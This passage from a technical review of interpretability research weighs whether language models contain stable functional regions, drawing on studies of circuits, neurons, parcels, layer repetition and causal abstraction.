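Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network by comparing circuits instead. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two kinds of task, with five main tasks of each kind. Formal tasks test whether the model gets the form of language right, for example by making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented noun. Functional tasks use language to do something else, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. The functional tasks also included the indirect-object task and Greater-Than.

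For each task, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. If a model had one language network, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with the circuits for other tasks. They also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of one task's performance another task's circuit can recover.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap (Jaccard index) | Median cross-task faithfulness |
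|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The results don't support a single language network, because two formal circuits overlapped only slightly more than a formal and a functional circuit did. Much of the overlap came from MLP blocks, all of which appeared in every circuit. Excluding the connections common to every task cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap across all pairs fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

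Cross-task faithfulness gave some support for separating formal tasks from the others. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster, and the separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons. They conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms even though their circuits contain different connections. But the shared part must be small or incomplete, since a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of another formal task's performance.

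These results don't directly contradict the localizer study, because the two methods use different comparisons. The localizer compares sentences with non-words, whereas a circuit for verb agreement comes from comparing "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which are both language. A unit that responds equally to any sentence has the same activation on both prompts, so EAP-IG gives it a score of zero. A general language region could therefore exist and still be missing from all of these circuits.

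### Specialized neurons in larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (August 2026) found much clearer divisions. They studied 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, based on which brain network supports each kind of thinking in people. Not all the tasks have been tested in brain scanners, so some assignments are informed guesses.

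The units are MLP neurons. For each task, the researchers used attribution patching on pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and kept the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the right answer (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). The sets for tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%.

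They then tested the neurons by intervention. While the model worked on one task, they took the neurons selected for a different task and replaced their activations with the ones they would have had on an alternative prompt. If the prompt was "86 + 15 =", for example, these neurons were given their activations from "86 + 16 =". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

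| Domain | Number of tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

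The pattern recurred in all six models, and the pairs of tasks that overlapped most were largely the same across models. The result is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

The domains had mostly different neurons, but these were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers.

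The large drops in accuracy are partly due to the kind of intervention, which replaces activations with ones that push the model toward a wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tested one model with mean ablation, which doesn't do this. The loss on other tasks in the same domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning, so the model kept most of its accuracy without these neurons. The specialization remained, because losses in other domains were still smaller, at under one point.

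Similar prompts could also explain some of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, and many of the arithmetic tasks pose the same kinds of problem in symbols and in words. Han and colleagues measured how alike the tasks' prompts were and tested whether sharing a domain still predicted overlap. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the effect of domain was 0.14 with the measure designed to match human judgments of sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. This suggests that similar wording or content explains part of the overlap, but not all.

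They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The researchers take this as evidence that the finer divisions appear only in models that can solve the problems.

### Why the overlaps differ

Han and colleagues' language tasks overlapped with each other by 9.9%, less than the 15% overlap among Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks. Han and colleagues' divisions still look clearer because language overlapped with other domains by only 1%, compared with 11% in Hanna and colleagues' study. The size of the selected sets probably explains much of this. Hanna and colleagues kept enough of the model to recover 85% of its performance, including the MLP blocks that every task used, while Han and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring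 neurons.

Han and colleagues' results with larger sets support this explanation. When they kept the top 5% of neurons instead of 0.1%, the average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 in the circuit study. The match may be partly a coincidence, since one study counted neurons and the other connections. Still, the results show that a strong division among the most important neurons can coexist with heavy sharing in the rest of the mechanism.

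Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks are small variations on one test of whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks are more varied, so they are a harder test of whether one network serves all of language.

Neither study shows that the same neurons matter on every prompt. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all of a task's examples before choosing the top 0.1%. Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur from one example to the next, even though removing a task's neurons specifically impairs that task. A region could therefore be reliable for a task as a whole even if different neurons in it matter on different prompts.

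### Modules sorted by activity alone

A different approach is to divide the whole model into parts without choosing the functions in advance. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues did this with the MLP neurons of three Qwen2.5 models. They recorded each neuron's average activity on 7,000 texts, then sorted the neurons and the texts into matching groups at the same time. A module is a group of neurons together with the texts on which they are unusually active.

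Their algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever module gives the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{average activity within modules} \times \frac{K}{\sum_k 1/n_k}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of modules, and $n_k$ is the number of neurons in module $k$ multiplied by its number of texts. The second factor measures balance and is higher when the values of $n_k$ are more similar for the same total. Two modules with $n_k = 100$ each would have a balance of 100, while modules with 190 and 10 would have a balance of 19.

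A language model labeled the modules based on the texts that activated them most. The labels included programming, mathematics and creative writing. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the programming module had neurons in many layers, with the most in layer 23. The mathematics and physics module had peaks at layers 15 and 32.

The researchers used a simple classifier to check that the modules were informative. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier used the average activity of ten modules to place 75–78% of new texts in the correct one of seven categories, compared with 14% for guessing. With modules from a standard clustering method, it reached 71–74%, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on the new algorithm.

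Yu and colleagues did not ablate any modules, so it is unclear whether the programming neurons help the model write code or merely become active when the model processes it. The method assigns each neuron to only one module, so the lack of overlap between modules isn't a discovery about the model. Programming, mathematics and writing modules recurred when the number of modules changed, but broad modules also split into narrower ones, such as formal and creative writing, so there may be no single correct number of modules.

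### NeuroCogMap's parcels

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (July 2026), Sun, Lu and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They called each group a parcel, the term neuroscientists use for divisions of the brain's surface. Their main map, of the model Gemma2-2B, has 270 parcels.

Features join the same parcel if they respond to similar sentences, with a small penalty for being in distant layers. The cost of putting feature $j$ in parcel $p$ is

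$$1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01\sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|,$$

where $z_j$ describes the feature's responses, $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average, $\ell_j$ is the feature's layer, and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features in layer $\ell$. Suppose a feature in layer 10 has a similarity of 0.80 to a parcel split evenly between layers 8 and 14. The cost is 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. Another parcel lies entirely in layer 10 and has a similarity of 0.78, so its cost is 0.22 and the feature goes there. The penalty is small enough that parcels still spread out. The one labeled "Contradiction Analysis" has features in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15.

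A language model labeled the parcels, but the researchers also tested them by intervention. They strengthened a parcel by adding its features' directions to the residual stream, or suppressed it by subtracting them. Suppressing the parcels linked to an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones. However, the researchers had chosen the links partly by measuring how steering each parcel changed the answers, which makes this result weaker evidence.

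Their experiment on refusals gives stronger evidence that parcels affect behavior. They compared cases where Gemma2-2B refused a harmful request with cases where it complied, then strengthened the parcels that were more active in refusals and suppressed those that were more active when it complied. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. The experiment doesn't show that each parcel performs the function in its label.

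To see whether parcels recur, Sun and colleagues compared Gemma2-2B with a larger Gemma model and a Llama model. They matched parcels by their written descriptions, using a language model as judge, so the matched parcels were bound to have similar meanings. The activity of matched parcels on the same texts was also more closely correlated than that of random pairs, which is more informative. The researchers describe the organization as only partly shared, and they didn't test retrained copies of one model.

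A parcel's role in errors can also reverse from one set of questions to another. A parcel labeled "Country Identification" was more active when Gemma2-2B gave false answers to questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, but on plain factual questions it was more active when the answers were true. Sun and colleagues suggest that recalling facts helps the model answer a plain question, but can lead to a false answer if the model doesn't also check a misleading premise. Someone who studied only the first set and suppressed this parcel to prevent false answers could make the model worse on the second.

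## The argument for explaining models by larger regions

Disrupting one group of neurons can damage arithmetic and leave grammar almost intact, as Han and colleagues found, while explanations built from single heads often change with the prompt or the training run. Results like these suggest an argument for explaining models by larger units:

1. A good explanation names units whose role is stable.
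2. Single heads often lack a stable role.
3. Larger units have one.
4. A description in terms of larger units can still predict the effects of interventions.

The larger units could be groups of neurons scattered over many layers, blocks of consecutive layers, or patterns of activity across a whole layer, and the evidence differs for each.

### The top-down view

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the site AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain behavior neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing what makes the model work.

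The size of the weights is a good reason not to expect a short explanation of a whole model, but a circuit is only supposed to explain one behavior. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because pressure and temperature predict the weather well without them. The comparison with weather assumes, without showing it, that a group of neurons has an equally useful summary, and it might not.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression loses edge cases, where failures are often most dangerous. This is a fair criticism of circuits, but it applies at least as strongly to coarser descriptions, which leave out more.

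They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treat patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit of analysis. To study honesty, for example, they record a model's activations on prompts that do and don't call for honesty, and fit a linear model to find a direction that separates the two sets. They can then monitor activity along this direction or change it. Using the direction to increase honesty raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

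The result shows that researchers can usefully change a model's behavior without identifying a circuit, but it doesn't show how the model determines what is true. It is also weak support for explaining models by larger regions. Although a direction can involve every entry of the residual stream, activity along it is a single number at each token, whereas a head's output can vary in many dimensions.

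### Does a unit need one stable role?

Stability matters because researchers want to apply what they learn on tested inputs to new ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding partly as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs. By that standard, a unit can have several roles as long as we know when it performs each one. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which has three recognizable roles, comes close to meeting it.

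A description can also become more stable without covering a larger unit. For example, "head 9.9 copies names" can be loosened to "some late head copies names", which may also hold in retrained copies of the model. Similarly, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks (2024)* cites precise studies of small neural circuits in animals, in which many different patterns of connections produced the same function. This is a reason to describe functions more abstractly, but the parts that perform them can still be small.

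### What unstable heads imply about size

There is plenty of evidence that labels for single heads fail on new inputs, but some of those failures came from bad labels. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small seemed to have different roles on two tests until McDougall and colleagues described both roles as copy suppression.

Even when a head does several unrelated jobs, the right unit of explanation isn't necessarily larger. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks don't naturally divide into architectural components such as neurons, heads and layers. If this counts against using heads, it also counts against using blocks of layers. Better units might be smaller than heads or cut across several of them, like the weight components that Bushnaq and colleagues found.

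A defender of larger regions can reply that smaller units haven't been very stable either. In Li and Subramani's tests, few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next, and autoencoder features recurred only somewhat more often. It is therefore reasonable to try larger units, but we still need evidence that their roles are stable and that this stability is informative about what they do.

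### Blocks of layers as regions

The simplest large region is a block of consecutive layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how much individual layers matter by deleting a layer or swapping two neighbors. They did this throughout four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on ordinary text, and the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. The middle layers were especially robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

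Zou and colleagues argue that this kind of robustness is incompatible with a purely circuit-based account, and Hendrycks and Hiscott call it a strong argument for the top-down approach. The robustness counts against the idea that every computation follows one fixed path. But if a model can lose a whole layer with little harm, that layer isn't indispensable either. Self-repair, which is compatible with circuits that contain backups, would produce the same result.

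High average agreement can also hide important changes. If a model keeps its top prediction 95% of the time, and the changes are independent from token to token, it would reproduce a full 20-token continuation only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$).

Lad and colleagues used the pattern of damage, along with several other measurements, to propose that models process text in four stages:

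| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine pieces of words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meaning in context | A simple classifier detects word senses best in the middle layers, while next-token predictions are still vague |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into likely next tokens | From about the midpoint, more neurons promote particular tokens |
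| Residual sharpening | Remove unsuitable candidates | Near the end, neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common than those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues found similar patterns in five families of models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some kinds of head, such as induction heads, also recur across many models, so this consistency isn't unique to large units. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. Most of the evidence for them is correlational, and the stages blend into each other.

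The stages are also broad. "Feature engineering" could include finding the subject of a verb, recalling a fact, and adding two numbers. To describe the first stage more specifically, Lad and colleagues examined individual heads. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. Researchers can use the stage to decide roughly where to look for such a head, then use the head to help explain how the stage works.

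### Running the same layers twice

If a block of layers performs one complete operation, running it twice might improve the result. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how David Noel Ng made a version of Qwen2-72B that ran seven of its middle layers twice, without changing any weights. In mid-2024, this version reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used six benchmarks.

In March 2026, Ng published a follow-up about Qwen3.5-27B on his site, dnhkng. For each pair of layers $(i, j)$, the model runs normally through layer $j-1$, returns to layer $i$, and continues to the end. Ng scored the resulting models on short tests of mathematics and emotional understanding. He released four versions, which repeat layer 33, layers 31–33, layers 30–34, and layers 26–33, respectively.

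Ng concludes that a core unit around layers 30–34 performs "a complete reasoning operation". But he reports that repeating layer 33 alone gives most of the benefit. The gain on emotional understanding rose only from 0.0945 to 0.1009 as the extra computation increased tenfold. If the operation required the whole unit, repeating one layer shouldn't work nearly as well.

The layers that help when repeated also vary between models. According to *CircuitProbe (2026)*, repeating layers 7–9 works for Qwen2.5-32B and layers 12–14 for Devstral-24B, and no known pattern predicts these positions. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) often got better results by repeating the attention parts of the first layers. When researchers train a model to use the repetition, blocks of four layers near the middle usually work best, according to *From Growing to Looping (2026)*.

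A more modest interpretation is that many layers gradually refine the same vector, and repeating some of them refines it a little further. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers (2026)* interprets its small gains this way. This would explain why many different blocks can help when repeated, even if none of them is a reasoning unit.

### What a higher benchmark score shows

If repeating a block improves a score, the block can process its own output without breaking the model, and a second pass helps on those questions overall, but we can't infer from this what the block does.

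Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated and skipped every block of layers in Qwen3-8B and tested the model on six subjects from a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy collapsed when the repeated or skipped block included layers from both sides of layer 6. The layers' predictions also changed sharply at layer 6. This is good evidence of a real boundary there, and it fits the idea that early and middle layers do different work.

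Repeating layers 18–22 improved accuracy. But a model with 36 layers has 666 possible blocks of consecutive layers, so the best one could have scored well partly by chance. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, used separate reasoning text, rather than benchmark scores, to choose nine layers of the same model to repeat. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on one set of mathematics problems and from 76.0% to 76.6% on a harder set, but neither gain was statistically significant. The two studies used different benchmarks, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

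A second pass can also raise a score without improving reasoning. Westerhoff and colleagues reexamined a system that chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. On the original prompts, its gains came from correcting the format of the answers. With a prompt that already fixed the format, the system's first choice was always the normal layer order.

They also searched for changes that would correct wrong answers to mathematics problems. Such a change was about 1.5 times as likely to exist if the original answer was close to the right one. They suggest that repeating or skipping layers mostly adjusts answers that the model has nearly reached. The most successful changes in Qwen3-8B involved many different blocks, and each helped with different questions, so the results don't point to a single region for mathematical reasoning.

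Sukthanker and Cameron found a similar problem in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which they trained to use a repeated block. Its accuracy was 48%, compared with 44% for a copy trained identically without the repetition. But the ordinary copy reached 54% when they made it stop reasoning and write an answer before it ran out of space, so some of the benefit came from finishing answers. With this help given to both models, the one with the repeated block still scored higher, at 57.3% against 54.8% for the best ordinary version that used no more computation. In models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, the repeated block brought no significant gain.

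To link a block to reasoning, researchers would have to show that repeating it helps reasoning more than it helps other abilities, and that the gain remains after they control for formatting and unfinished answers. They would also have to work out what information the second pass through the block changes.

### When is a coarse description causal?

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple description matches what happens inside a network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, with a simpler one whose variables summarize many parts of the network. The simpler model can leave out almost all the details, but it must correctly predict what happens when researchers change those variables.

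Let $\tau$ translate the state of the network into the variables of the simple model, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention $i$ on the network into an intervention on the simple model. The requirement is

$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{simple model after } \omega(i).$$

We should get the same result whether we intervene before or after simplifying. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks (2025)* uses this condition to define when two causal models are compatible.

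Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we think it first adds $a$ and $b$, stores the sum in region R, and then adds $c$. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copy the activations of R from the second run into the first. R should now hold 4 + 5 = 9, so the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12.

- If it answers 12, the description has passed this test.
- If it still answers 6, the network doesn't use R in the way we thought.
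- If it answers 15, R probably also carries the third number or the finished answer, so it is too large.

This is an interchange intervention. One failure is enough to refute an exact match, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations (2023)* illustrates. In practice, researchers report how often the prediction is right. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every part of a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with weather or brains. They can therefore test descriptions of regions in a model much more strictly than descriptions of brain regions.

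So a description in terms of large units can be causal, but passing the test isn't enough to make it a good explanation. If the simple model has only an input, a middle step and an output, the entire residual stream after some layer can serve as the middle step. Copying all of it at every position from another prompt produces that prompt's answer, as predicted, but we learn almost nothing about the computation.

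The translation $\tau$ also has to be limited, because a flexible enough translation can itself perform the computation that is being attributed to the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on $\tau$, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the indirect-object task, with a perfect score.

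Copying a whole region avoids this problem because it doesn't require a learned translation. However, a researcher who tries many regions will find some that pass by chance. Testing the chosen region on new prompts would help, as would running the same search on a network with random weights.

### Stable because every task needs it

The most serious objection to explaining models by larger regions is that the regions' roles may be stable only because they contribute to every task. A computer's power supply has the same role whatever program is running, but it doesn't explain how any program works. The first layer of a transformer is similar, since removing it ruined the predictions of every model that Lad and colleagues tested. Li and Subramani's circuits of whole components were also consistent but barely specific to their tasks.

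A larger unit's greater stability across prompts isn't enough to show that it is a better unit, because merging components can create stability automatically. Suppose one head matters on half of a task's prompts and another head matters on the rest. Together they matter on every prompt. If we keep adding components, we eventually get the whole model, which has the perfectly stable role of predicting the next token.

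Describing two heads as one unit loses nothing important if they write the same information, because later layers can then use them interchangeably. But if one head copies names and the other tracks punctuation, a single label hides that difference. Interchange interventions can help distinguish these cases by testing whether later layers respond to the unit as the description predicts.

Defenders of functional regions can point out that not all regions are equally general. The neurons Han and colleagues identified for formal reasoning affected other formal tasks much more than language tasks, so their stability can't come only from supporting every task. This is a good reply to doubts about specificity, but we can know which neurons matter for arithmetic without knowing how the model computes 101 from "86 + 15 =".

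For some purposes, it may be enough to know which part of a model affects a behavior. Sun, Lu and colleagues changed how often a model refused harmful requests by adjusting groups of features, without knowing how those features produced a refusal. But the role of their "Country Identification" parcel reversed between two sets of questions, so anyone who uses a region to control a model needs to test it on far more than the behavior they want to change.

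A more specific claim about what a region stores would partly explain the computation. Researchers could test such a claim by copying the activations of the arithmetic neurons from "40 + 16 =" into the model's run on "86 + 15 =". The model should answer 102 if those neurons carry the second number, or 56 if they carry the finished sum. A drop in accuracy would show only that the neurons affect the answer.
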